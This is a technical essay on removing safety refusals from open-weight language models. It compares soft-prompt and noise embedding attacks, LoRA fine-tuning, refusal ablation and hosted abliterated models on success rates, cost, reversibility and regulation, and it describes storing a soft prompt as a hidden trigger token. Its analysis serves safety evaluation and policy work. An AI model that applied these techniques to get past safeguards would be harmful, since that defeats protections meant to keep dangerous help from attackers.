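| Schwinn and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | HarmBench, standard requests | 100 |
| Dubey and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | JailbreakBench | 58 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | AdvBench | 49.2 |
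| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | HarmBench, wider selection | 39.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | AdvBench | 18.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench, wider selection | 16.9 |

All six figures are for soft prompts fitted to one request at a time. Differences between the models can't fully explain why the figures vary, because Llama 2 7B has figures of both 100 and 39.4 percent.

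The number of tries accounts for some of the difference. Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's answer 20 times in the course of each search and counted the request as a success if any of those answers was harmful. If each of $k$ tries has an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If tries were independent, an attack that works 10 percent of the time would succeed within 20 tries on 88 percent of requests, and one that works 20 percent of the time would succeed on 99 percent. The real effect is smaller because each soft prompt in a search is a small adjustment of the one before, but it can still be large. In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues report that success on Llama 2 rose from 68.5 percent to 100 percent when they counted any harmful answer during the search, instead of only the answer given when the model first produced the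 agreeing opening.

Someone running a model at home can try an attack as often as they like, so counting it as successful if any try works is a reasonable way to measure what a patient attacker can do. But comparing two attacks this way is misleading if only one gets the extra tries. Schwinn and colleagues don't make clear whether they counted this way when they compared soft prompts with fine-tuning. If they did, the effect was probably small, because they usually check once every ten steps, and a search that stops after 20 steps allows few checks.

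The tests also differ in how much help the model gets and how strict the judges are. Schwinn and colleagues combined their soft prompts with prefilling. Li and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if both judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated it harmful. The judges agreed on 88 percent of answers overall, so requiring both must have lowered every attack's success rate.

Success rates also depend on the benchmark, so rates from different benchmarks can't be compared. Li and colleagues' attack, which adjusts the vectors of the request's own words, drew harmful answers to 72 to 79 percent of AdvBench requests, depending on the model, but only 38 to 50 percent of HarmBench requests on the same four models. The attack failed on all four models for more than a third of HarmBench requests, compared with about one in twenty AdvBench requests.

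Li and colleagues' attack succeeded more often than soft prompts on every model and both benchmarks, often by a wide margin. Much of that lead may come from retrying failed requests for up to four rounds, rather than from changing the request's own vectors instead of adding new ones. On AdvBench, after one round, the attack's share of answers without a refusal phrase was lower than that of soft prompts on three of the four models (22 percent against 41 percent on Llama 2). By the fourth round, it was higher on all four. Refusal phrases are a crude measure, but it would be worth testing soft prompts with the same three extra rounds.

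### Random noise and refusal ablation

Dubey and colleagues report the highest success rates. They ran each attack 20 times per request on six models, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and counted a request as a success if any run produced a harmful answer. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the answers, and the researchers read every one it labelled unsafe. For refusal ablation, they used the cones of refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

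| Requests answered harmfully (%) | No attack | Soft prompt | Refusal ablation | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 58 | 92 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13 | 95 | 94 | 100 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 75 | 96 | 100 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56 | 88 | 93 | 100 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 70 | 89 | 100 |
| Mean | 48 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 100 |

Noise reached 100 percent success within 20 runs on five of the six models, and on Llama 3.1 it needed an average of only 1.8 runs. On Qwen2.5, it had succeeded on 93 percent of requests after 20 runs, slightly behind refusal ablation (94 percent), soft prompts (95) and the removal of neurons (96) at 20 runs each. The researchers kept running it until it succeeded on the last seven requests, which took up to 160 runs.

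The researchers say that extra runs did not help the other attacks, whose 20 answers to a request were usually all of the same kind. Noise has an advantage here because each draw gives the model a different input, so one failed try is little evidence that the next will fail too. A soft prompt that has failed tends to keep failing. However, noise's 100 percent figure depends on a person or program sorting through the failures to find the answer that worked.

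The six-point gap between noise and refusal ablation needn't mean that noise makes six percent more serious misuse possible. On Llama 3.1 and GLM-4, the requests that succeeded only with noise included a treatment plan for someone with AIDS, a guide to treating schizophrenia and a bot that recommends investments. JailbreakBench includes these because a chatbot shouldn't pose as a doctor or a financial adviser. A model with its refusals removed might well have answered them, but with general advice that the judge considered safe. Two much nastier requests, about harassing a colleague and attacking a school, also succeeded only with noise, so its advantage was not confined to borderline cases.

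The table does not include fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues did not test it either, so neither source can show that an embedding attack succeeds more often than fine-tuning. Both can help rank embedding attacks against one another, and Dubey and colleagues also give good evidence that refusal ablation is more reliable than a soft prompt on most models.

### When the attack makes the model less harmful

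The Mistral 7B row of the table is strange because every attack except noise scored lower than no attack. With no attack, the model answered 99 percent of the requests harmfully at least once in 20 runs. With a soft prompt, that fell to 70 percent. Dubey and colleagues call Mistral "simply unsafe" and don't explain the drop.

One possible reason is that the soft prompt damaged the answers. A model that rarely refuses in all 20 runs has few refusals left to remove, so the attack can add few successes but can still damage the output. The search does not reward sensible text after the agreeing opening. Schwinn and colleagues saw this kind of damage on models hardened against attack. When they started the search from one character repeated several times, the model often filled its answer with that character, so they had to start from an ordinary sentence instead. Dubey and colleagues put nonsense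 and endless loops in a separate "degenerate" category, which counts as a success only if the repeated text is itself harmful.

The counting method could also explain the drop. Suppose that without an attack, Mistral gives a harmful answer to each request on one run in five. Over 20 independent runs, it would score 99 percent. Now suppose a soft prompt makes the model give the same kind of answer to a request every time, and those answers are harmful for 70 percent of requests. The score would fall from 99 to 70 percent, even though the share of harmful answers had risen from 20 to 70 percent. These numbers are invented, but the example fits the report that attacked models rarely varied from run to run.

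If the soft prompt damages Mistral's output, an attacker would do better without it. If it only makes the answers more uniform, the attacker gets harmful answers more reliably on most requests but can no longer get them on the rest. Counting the harmful, harmless and degenerate answers among all 2,000 runs, with and without the soft prompt, would show which explanation is correct.

### Agreeing, making sense and being right

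To help an attacker, a model must agree, write something coherent, and get the facts right. Most success rates measure only whether it agrees, or whether it agrees and writes coherently.

Whether a model agrees to a request is a poor guide to whether its answer is harmful. When Li and colleagues ran soft prompts on Llama 3.2 with AdvBench, 82.7 percent of the answers contained no refusal phrase, but both judges rated the answer harmful in only 18.1 percent of cases. In one typical failure of their own attack, the model agreed to write a manual on building a weapon but produced only nine chapter headings, ending with a glossary, references and an index. This answer would count as a success if attacks were scored by the absence of refusal phrases.

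Counting answers without refusal phrases can also miss harmful ones. On a Qwen3 model, the judges found 72.7 percent of the answers to Li and colleagues' attack harmful, though only 38.7 percent were free of refusal phrases. The list includes general words about law and safety, which can easily appear in an answer that goes on to help. This is another reason to be wary of the preprint's comparison with fine-tuning, which used such a list to calculate success rates.

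To check for coherence, Schwinn and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a language model. Attacked models wrote text with lower perplexity than unattacked ones, and the researchers took this as a sign that the attack had not harmed quality. Low perplexity does rule out random gibberish, but it can't rule out the looping that Dubey and colleagues found, because repeated sentences are also very predictable. The researchers also used a classifier to rate how toxic the answers were, and the soft prompt raised toxicity more than fine-tuning did. In the preprint, they warn that the classifier mostly catches explicit language and often misses subtler harm. It might give a very low toxicity score to dangerous instructions that are accurate and calmly worded.

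Fine-tuning has an advantage here because the attacker trains on complete answers, not just openings. Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from each of several models before and after LoRA. For the base Mistral 7B, which hasn't been trained as an assistant, four of the ten were incoherent before and none were afterwards. The sample is tiny, but it shows that removing refusals needn't make a model's writing worse. Fine-tuning can still do serious damage when the attacker cares only about compliance. With no limit on lost capability, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B under full fine-tuning fell from 59 percent on MMLU-Pro to 18 percent, not far above guessing, so the researchers discarded such versions.

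An exam like MMLU-Pro can show whether a fine-tuned model has kept its general knowledge. It is less useful for a soft prompt fitted to a single request, because the attacker will use that soft prompt for nothing else. To find out whether the harmful answers are accurate, one would have to check them directly. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether forcing the model to begin by agreeing makes it fabricate more. StrongREJECT doesn't settle whether the answers are accurate either, because a false answer can still score well for being specific and convincing.

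The paper comes closest to measuring accuracy with a 55-question Harry Potter quiz, given to a version of Llama 2 trained to forget the books. The original Llama 2 answered 34.5 percent correctly. The retrained version answered 3.6 percent correctly, which rose to 30.9 percent under the best embedding attack. So the attack drew out true information and didn't just make the model appear to comply.

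However, the original model had only one attempt at each question, while the attacked model got credit if the right keyword appeared at any of the search's 100 steps, including in text that the researchers read out from its intermediate layers. Schwinn and colleagues report in the preprint that the attack's best score was 25.5 percent when they counted only the final layer, which produces the answers a user would see. The forgetful model scored 27.8 percent without an attack when it was asked each question 100 times, with more randomness in its choice of words. On this quiz, then, the attack recovered facts about as well as asking repeatedly.

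Some of the correct answers would have been little help to anyone who didn't already know them. Asked for the name of Hagrid's giant spider, the attacked model twice began to reply without giving a name, switched to discussing a character in the series, then gave the spider's name as an emoji, "also known as Aragog". The researchers could mark this as correct because they had a list of the right keywords, which an attacker with a hundred answers to a chemistry question would not have.

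## What do the attacks cost, and can they be undone?

Some attacks cost the attacker once, and others cost something with every request. Someone who retrains a model or removes its refusal direction does the work at the start, and after that a harmful request takes no more computing than a harmless one. Someone who fits a soft prompt to a single request, or tries random noise on it, has to start again with the next request. If $F$ is the one-off cost, $v$ the cost of each request and $n$ the number of requests, the total is

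$$C(n) = F + nv$$

Most embedding attacks have a small $F$ and a larger $v$, so they should suit an attacker who wants only a few answers. How few depends heavily on the model's size. The exception is a universal soft prompt, whose $F$ and $v$ are more like those of fine-tuning.

### Small models

Dubey and colleagues timed their attacks through Google Colab on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Random noise typically produced the first harmful answer to a request within a minute on all six models, which have between 1.5 and 9 billion weights. An improved version of the text attack GCG needed 7 minutes on the smallest model and 29 on Llama 3.1 8B. Refusal ablation took roughly ten times as long as noise, but most of that time went to finding the directions to remove. After that, each request took about as long as with noise.

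So using noise saves the attacker only the preparation. If that takes ten minutes, an attacker with one request saves ten minutes, while one with a hundred requests saves six seconds per request.

Adding noise also takes some preparation, which the timings don't include. The right amount differs between models. The amounts Dubey and colleagues settled on ranged from 6 percent to 240 percent of the size of the prompt's own vectors, so an attacker can't reuse one model's value on another and has to try several amounts on a sample of requests. Dubey and colleagues describe this search as easy, and it probably is.

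Schwinn and colleagues (2024) report much shorter times for soft prompts, between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds per request on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. GCG took over 22 minutes on the same models. Dubey and colleagues, however, found soft prompts slower than noise. The two groups most likely timed different things. Schwinn and colleagues ran 200 steps on ordinary models and 2,000 on two hardened ones, yet they report almost the same times for both kinds, so those times can't cover the whole search. Llama 2 began to agree after nine steps on average, which could plausibly take about a second. An attacker who wants a usable answer also has to wait for the model to write it, and may have to try again.

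Fine-tuning a small model is also quick. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used one GPU and less than $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights. Gade and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, also spent less than $200 to remove it from the 13-billion-weight version. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, used a single GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 3 8B in one minute and from Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes.

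Dubey and colleagues also needed about one minute to get a single answer using noise. If both figures hold for the same 8-billion-weight model, fine-tuning takes less total time from the second request onward. This comparison leaves out the time it takes to collect training examples and get the software working, which for most people would be much longer than a minute. But that time depends on skill and preparation, and the embedding attacker also has to get software working.

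### Steps and memory

Schwinn and colleagues claim that a universal soft prompt is "considerably less expensive" than fine-tuning because it took 9 steps to match what fine-tuning achieved in 50 and needed less memory.

The steps aren't comparable, though. Each fine-tuning step processed ten conversations per GPU, so 50 steps processed 500 per GPU. The formula for a universal soft prompt averages over all of the roughly 100 training requests, so 9 steps would have processed about 900 requests if the researchers followed it literally. The requests were probably shorter than the conversations, so the soft prompt may still have taken less computing, but the ratio of 9 to 50 doesn't show that it did.

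As for memory, the paper gives a figure of 25 percent and leaves it unclear whether the attack needs a quarter of the memory or a quarter less. Either way, the saving probably has little to do with how few numbers a soft prompt contains. The rank-8 LoRA described earlier for Llama 3 8B trains about 3.4 million numbers. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes for each trained number, to store its value, its gradient and some running averages, so the LoRA needs

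$$3.4 \text{ million} \times 16 \text{ bytes} \approx 55 \text{ megabytes}$$

The model's own weights take up about 16 gigabytes, and an attacker who trained nothing would save only a third of a percent of that.

The rest of the memory holds intermediate results, which the GPU needs to calculate gradients. These grow with the amount of text in each step, so an attacker short of memory can process one conversation at a time instead of ten. Soft prompts also need gradients. Random noise and the standard form of refusal ablation don't, so they need little more memory than running the model does. Memory use therefore depends mostly on whether an attack uses gradients, and only some embedding attacks do.

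### Large models

The models that worry governments are about a hundred times larger than the ones in these tests. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 753 billion weights and uses 40 billion of them for each token. According to overfeed.news' *Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (2026), which cites NVIDIA, even a compressed version needs about 464 gigabytes of GPU memory to run, or at least six 80-gigabyte GPUs.

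Anthropic removed the refusals from GLM-5.3 to see how easily attackers could do it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. According to the summary in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), removing the refusals by abliteration took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400, and Anthropic estimated that a team that had done it before would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200.

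These are surprisingly large numbers for such a simple method. Suppose that an attacker uses the 256 instructions of Arditi and colleagues, each 100 tokens long. Running them through the model takes about two operations per active weight for each token:

$$256 \times 100 \times 2 \times 40 \text{ billion} \approx 2 \times 10^{15} \text{ operations}$$

A good GPU could in theory do that in a few seconds. Testing many candidate directions multiplies the work, but is unlikely to account for 2,200 hours. Most of the time presumably went to failed attempts, measuring the results, and GPUs sitting idle while waiting for people. Anthropic's lower estimate for an experienced team is consistent with this. If so, the $4,400 mostly paid for learning how to do it on a new model.

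No one seems to have published a price for removing GLM-5.3's refusals by fine-tuning. The nearest figure comes from *GLM 5.2 ablated*, an anonymous uploader's page about an altered copy of the 743.5-billion-weight previous version. The uploader trained a LoRA on 4,876 examples in about 9.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, or 76 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's figures, that would be about $150. The uploader had already ablated the refusals and was training the model for another purpose, so this isn't the price of a fine-tuning attack, but it shows that training a model of this size on a few thousand examples costs hundreds of dollars at most.

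No timing has been published for an embedding attack on such a large model either, so the cost can only be roughly estimated. Six GPUs at $2 an hour each cost $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute. If noise still produced a harmful answer within a minute, each answer would cost about 20 cents. An attacker could get 6,000 answers for the $1,200 that an experienced team would spend on abliteration.

The cost argument for embedding attacks is strongest for a lone attacker with a new, very large model and a few dozen questions, who might well find adding noise much cheaper than doing their own abliteration. However, prefilling costs nothing beyond running the model, and Vonk reports that it worked in 92 percent of Anthropic's trials on GLM-5.3. Embedding attacks would therefore save money only on requests where prefilling fails. Once someone else publishes an altered copy of the model, the attacker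 could also use that instead of doing their own abliteration.

### After one person has done the work

If $m$ people share one altered model and each makes $n$ requests, the cost per request is

$$\frac{F}{mn} + v$$

Anthropic's $4,400, split among a thousand users, comes to $4.40 each. The skill required also matters less as the number of users grows, because only one of them needs to have it.

Even that person needs less skill than they used to. Arditi and colleagues published their paper on the refusal direction in June 2024. That same month, Labonne (2024) published a tutorial with ready-made code, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*. Tools now automate the process. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one called Heretic, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine". He considers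 the refusals a form of censorship.

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. The tags don't show how well the removal worked, how capable the models are, or how many are copies of one another. But an attacker needs only one capable model whose safeguards no longer work. One uploader says their altered GLM-5.3 refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

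These copies appear quickly. Vonk writes that Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety testing. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a report from a Taiwanese business outlet, dates the launch of a commercial version without refusals to August 31. The altered model therefore went on sale about three days after the weights were released.

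The seller is a startup called Abliteration. It runs the altered model itself and doesn't let customers download the weights, according to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). The service costs $20 a month (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). The startup has competitors. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* passes customers' requests to any of several providers that run altered versions of GLM-5.3 and of a DeepSeek model.

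An embedding attacker has to run GLM-5.3 on hardware they control, because ordinary hosted services accept only text. Twenty dollars rents six GPUs for an hour and forty minutes, or pays for a month's subscription to an altered version of the model. The subscriber needs no GPU, training data or knowledge of how language models work.

On November 14, 2026, the unaltered GLM-5.3 cost $3.60 per million output tokens, up from $1.40 the day before, according to overfeed.news. At that price, a thousand-token answer cost about a third of a cent. Providers can charge so little because many customers share the same machines. An embedding attacker who rents a whole set of GPUs to ask a few questions also pays for the time the GPUs sit idle.

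The drawback of a hosted service is that the provider could keep records, refuse some requests or close the customer's account. Abliteration's model won't write text about child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to 商傳媒. But the company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises "zero retention by default", so a customer may not leave much of a record. Someone who doesn't trust that promise can download an altered model instead, if they have the hardware to run it.

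### Do people share soft prompts?

There seems to be no comparable trade in soft prompts, though nothing technical prevents someone from publishing one for each popular model. The files are tiny, and a universal soft prompt usually works on requests it wasn't fitted to.

The most likely reason is that an altered model is more convenient. It runs in any ordinary chat program, and the user types requests as usual. To use a soft prompt, they would need software that accepts vectors as input and the exact version of the model that the soft prompt was made for. Since altered copies are free, there seems to be little reason to use a soft prompt instead.

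The one good reason to share a soft prompt instead of an altered model is file size. Each altered copy of GLM-5.3 is a download of hundreds of gigabytes, and somebody has to host it. The nearest thing to a shared soft prompt is an attempt to avoid this problem. *Autoresearch* (Suiche, 2026), which follows a post titled *Abliteration Without Redistributing the Model*, reduced refusals in seven large open-weight models using control vectors, which the software adds to the internal states while the model runs. Someone who already has the original model needs only the small file of vectors. A soft prompt could do the same job, but so could a refusal direction or a LoRA, and people already have tools for those.

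The table compares the four ways of getting past refusals. "B" stands for billions of weights, and the year is when the source was published. The GPU price is $2 an hour, as implied by Anthropic's figures.

| | Embedding attack | Fine-tuning | Refusal ablation | Downloading an altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off computing | None for a soft prompt fitted to one request; for noise, a short search that nobody timed | 1 minute (8B) or 30 minutes (70B) on one GPU, 2024; a LoRA for another purpose took 76 GPU-hours (743.5B, 2026) | Minutes (1.5B to 9B, 2026); 600 to 2,200 GPU-hours (753B, 2026) | None |
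| Extra computing per request | About a second for a soft prompt to get agreement (7B to 8B, 2024); up to a minute for noise (1.5B to 9B, 2026) | None | None | None |
| Memory | Soft prompt: more than running the model. Noise: about the same | More than running the model | About the same as running the model, in the standard form | Enough to run the model: 464 GB (753B, compressed, 2026); none if a provider runs it |
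| Money | About 3 cents per request for noise (1.5B to 9B, 2026) | Under $200 (70B, 2023) | $1,200 to $4,400 (753B, 2026) | Free, or $20 a month for hosted access (753B, 2026) |
| Data | The request and an agreeing opening; noise needs only the request | 100 conversations (7B, 2024) | 256 instructions without answers (1.8B to 72B, 2024) | None |
| Skill | Some programming | Some programming, with public recipes | Little, with automated tools | Almost none |
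| What it leaves behind | Nothing in the model; perhaps a small file | An adapter file or altered weights | Altered weights, or a small file if done at run time | A copy of the model, or an account with a provider |
| How to reverse it | Stop adding the vectors | Detach the adapter or reload the original | Reload the original | Delete the copy or stop using the service |

### What the model loses

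An attack that damages the model's general ability also makes it less useful to the attacker, particularly for difficult work. Ablation seems to do little such damage. Vonk reports that Anthropic's abliterated version of GLM-5.3 refused between 2 and 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90 percent, and did no worse on science questions. Arditi and colleagues tested smaller models and found little change on most general exams, although scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

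With fine-tuning, how much a model's exam score drops depends on how careful the attacker is. Some of the models that Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned lost no more than a tenth of their score, and others lost far more.

There is very little evidence on how much soft prompts harm a model's output. Schwinn and colleagues measured only how predictable and how toxic the text was. In the Harry Potter test, soft prompts with larger vectors were associated with less predictable text and fewer correct answers, so making the vectors too large does seem to harm the output. Too much noise also harms it. As Dubey and colleagues increased the noise, more of the answers turned into nonsense, loops or replies in the wrong language.

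A useful test would be to attach a universal soft prompt to every question in a hard exam and measure how much worse the model does. Any damage would disappear once the soft prompt is removed, whereas a careless fine-tuning run damages every later answer until the attacker restores the original weights.

### Undoing an attack

For the attacker, every attack in the table is easy to undo, as long as they still have the original model or can download it again. The attacks differ if the original is gone. With LoRA, an attacker who merged the correction into the weights but kept the two small matrices can subtract it again:

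$$W = W' - BA$$

This gives back the original, apart from rounding errors. Abliteration is different because it deletes information. Take any vector $u$ with one entry for each column of $W$. The matrices $W$ and $W + \hat{r}u^{\top}$ then give exactly the same result once the refusal direction has gone:

$$(I - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top})(W + \hat{r}u^{\top}) = (I - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top})W$$

This is because $\hat{r}$ has length one, so $(I - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top})\hat{r} = 0$. Nobody can tell from the edited weights alone which of these matrices was the original, so abliteration is permanent in theory, whereas a soft prompt can be fully removed. This makes almost no difference in practice, because anyone can download the original model and few attackers want to restore its refusals.

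Reversibility matters more to other people, who might want to undo an attacker's changes. A hosting platform can remove an altered model from its site. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 the platform removed an altered GLM-5.3 that its uploader had labelled for offensive hacking. Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, though users have to accept conditions before downloading the files. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

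The label seems to have mattered more than the weights. Removing a model's refusals doesn't in itself break the policy, so an uploader can apparently stay within the rules by describing the model differently. Taking a model down also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, but it still has some value. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is a long way from distributing such models to everyone.

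A platform that wanted to look at the weights could do so. If an uploader ablated a single direction, the difference between each edited matrix and the original is

$$W - W' = \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W$$

Every column of this difference is a multiple of $\hat{r}$. This pattern is very unlikely to arise by accident, and a program could check for it, though compressing the model afterwards or removing several directions would make it harder to find. The platform can't check for private soft prompts, because the attacker never uploads anything.

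Hugging Face could take down a published soft prompt just as it can take down a published fine-tuned model, and it wouldn't see either one if the attacker kept it private. But a soft prompt is a small file, so it is easier to share by other means. Removing a 464-gigabyte model from the platform inconveniences anyone who wants to distribute it, whereas people could email a soft prompt or a refusal direction.

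The developer can do the least, because nobody can revoke access to a downloaded model, as newsroomamerica.com's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) points out. The developer can train the next version differently, and existing soft prompts would probably fail on it, since the attacker fitted them to the old weights. But the old version and its soft prompts remain available. An attacker would have a reason to switch only if the new version were more capable, and could then make a new soft prompt for it.

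### What the law counts as modifying a model

An embedding attack almost certainly falls outside the European Union's rules for people who modify general-purpose AI models. The AI Act puts duties on a model's provider, such as keeping technical documentation. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, whether someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider depends mainly on how much computing the modification used. As a rule of thumb, they do if it used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

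The rule concerns training that turns one model into another. A soft prompt changes the model's input but not the model, so someone who uses one has no new model to put on the market. Even if the search for a soft prompt counts as training, it would use far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

What is more striking is that the other attacks don't come near it either. Where the modifier can't find out how much computing the original took, the guidelines use fixed figures instead. For the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. Suppose that Anthropic's GPUs worked at $10^{15}$ operations per second for all 2,200 hours, which is generous:

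$$2{,}200 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 8 \times 10^{21}$$

This is about one four-hundredth of the threshold. It would also fall below the lower threshold for other general-purpose models, a third of $10^{23}$. A LoRA that took 76 GPU-hours used even less compute. The Commission chose compute as a sign that a modification has significantly changed a model's capabilities or risks. Removing refusals can greatly change the risks with very little compute, so a compute threshold doesn't capture it.

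The United States has no equivalent rule. 商傳媒 reports that the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework in August 2026 for checking the safety of new models before release, but that it doesn't cover open models. No federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight. He was referring to an abliterated model that was for sale and had a website, so regulators could at least find it.

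## Can an embedding attack do anything that fine-tuning cannot?

Embedding attacks give no new abilities to someone who can edit a model's weights. The token embedding table is part of the weights, so that person can write a soft prompt into it and get the same answers by typing ordinary text. An embedding attack may still be quicker or more convenient.

### Storing a soft prompt in the model

Suppose an attacker has found a universal soft prompt of 20 vectors, $s_1, \dots, s_{20}$. They could use software that adds these vectors after each request. Or they could pick 20 tokens that hardly anyone uses, $u_1, \dots, u_{20}$, and overwrite those tokens' rows in the table, so that the new table $E'$ has

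$$E'(u_i) = s_i$$

and otherwise matches the old table $E$. Then for any request $x$ that doesn't contain those tokens,

$$E'(x \,\|\, u_1 \dots u_{20}) = E(x) \,\|\, s_1 \dots s_{20}$$

The left side is what the first layer receives when the attacker types the request and the 20 odd tokens into the edited model, and the right side is what it receives in an embedding attack on the original model. The two are equal and the layers haven't changed, so every possible answer has the same probability in both cases.

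So every universal soft prompt has an equivalent weight edit. It also has an equivalent fine-tuning run, because the attacker can find the vectors by training those 20 rows and leaving all the other weights alone. (Some models also use the table to choose their output, so changing a row affects how often the model writes that token. An attacker can avoid this by giving the model a separate table for output.)

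Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024), in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, did this with a single vector. They fitted it to 10 harmful requests and stored it as the embedding of the letter "é". They then added the letter to 100 other harmful requests and counted a success if the model gave a reasonable answer instead of refusing. For comparison, they fitted a string of ordinary text with GCG.

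| Harmful requests answered, out of 100 | Text string (GCG) | One stored vector |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 51 | 96 |
| Vicuna 13B | 48 | 95 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 82 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 60 |

With more vectors, success on Llama 2 rose to 88. The edited models scored the same as before on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. This fits the argument, since changing one row alters a model's behavior only when someone uses that row's token.

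The attack by Yang and colleagues requires overwriting part of the model file, because the token table is stored there. They describe the attack as leaving the weights unmodified because they don't count the table as weights. In Llama 2 7B, one row of the table is 4,096 numbers, or about one in every 1.6 million of the model's weights.

Storing the vector in the embedding table also lets anyone with the edited model use the attack in an ordinary chat program by typing "é". The model keeps refusing harmful requests until someone types that character, so a hosting platform that tested it with ordinary harmful requests would find nothing wrong. Fine-tuning can also hide a trigger, as jailbreak-tuning does. The changed row is easy to find by comparing the embedding table with the original.

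The argument only covers what is possible, so it doesn't show that a defence against one kind of weight edit will work against another. LoRA usually doesn't change the token embedding table, so a developer who has only checked that a model withstands LoRA has not tested it against the edit that Yang and colleagues made.

### Attacks on a single request

Many embedding attacks have no universal soft prompt to store. Li and colleagues adjust the vectors of one request, and Dubey and colleagues add fresh noise on every try. The attacker could store the resulting vectors, but this would be pointless because they already have the answer by the time they know which vectors to store. A request of 30 tokens would need 30 new rows in the table, with a separate row for each copy of a word that appears twice with different noise.

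The storage argument shows that if an embedding attack can make the model answer a request, some edit to the model can too. It doesn't show that a single edit, made in advance, can do as well as a separate search for each request. Even the best fine-tuned models in *TamperBench* fell short of a perfect score, so there may be requests that they handle badly and a separate search would handle well. But an attacker who has trouble with one request can also fine-tune the model for that request, though an embedding attack might be faster.

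The argument fails for people who can run a model but can't edit it. For example, an administrator might control the model file on a university server while the software lets students submit their own vectors. A student could then carry out an embedding attack but couldn't fine-tune the model. If the model is open-weight, though, the student can download a copy and edit that, provided they have a computer that can run it. So for open-weight models, this exception mostly covers people who can run the model only on someone else's hardware.

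### What an added vector can change

Fine-tuning can do at least as much as a stored soft prompt. To show that it can do more, we need a task that a model can learn through fine-tuning but not through a soft prompt.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, looked for such a task by studying attention, the step in each layer that mixes information between tokens. For each position $i$, the model computes a score $z_{ij}$ for every position $j$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

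$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\sum_r \exp(z_{ir})}$$

The output $t_i$ is an average over all positions, using these weights. Now put one extra vector $s$ in front of the request. This adds a term to the sum in the denominator but leaves the scores between the request's own tokens as they were. If the extra vector receives a weight of $a'_{is}$, then every other weight shrinks by the same factor:

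$$a'_{ij} = a_{ij}\,(1 - a'_{is})$$

For example, suppose a token originally puts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three others. If the extra vector takes half of the total, these become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The token that mattered most still matters most, and by the same ratio. The layer's output becomes

$$t'_i = (1 - a'_{is})\, t_i + a'_{is}\, W_V s$$

where $W_V$ is the layer's value matrix. The extra vector can therefore only pull the output towards $W_V s$, which is the same for every request. Fine-tuning can change the matrices that produce the scores, and so it can change which tokens matter to which.

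Petrov and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with prefix-tuning on tiny models. Prefix-tuning adds trained vectors at every layer instead of just at the input, so it can do everything a soft prompt in front of the request can do and more. They trained a one-layer model to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91 percent of the time. They then used each method to try to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85 percent accuracy and prefix-tuning reached 0 percent.

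They got very different results when the model already had the skill. They trained another model on four tasks with nothing in the input to indicate which one to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. Prefix-tuning for any one task raised its accuracy to at least 90 percent. Prefix-tuning also got a larger model trained on the same four tasks to combine two of them, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93 percent accuracy. But it reached only 1 percent accuracy on replacing each digit with the number of times it appeared in the list, a task that none of the four had prepared the model for.

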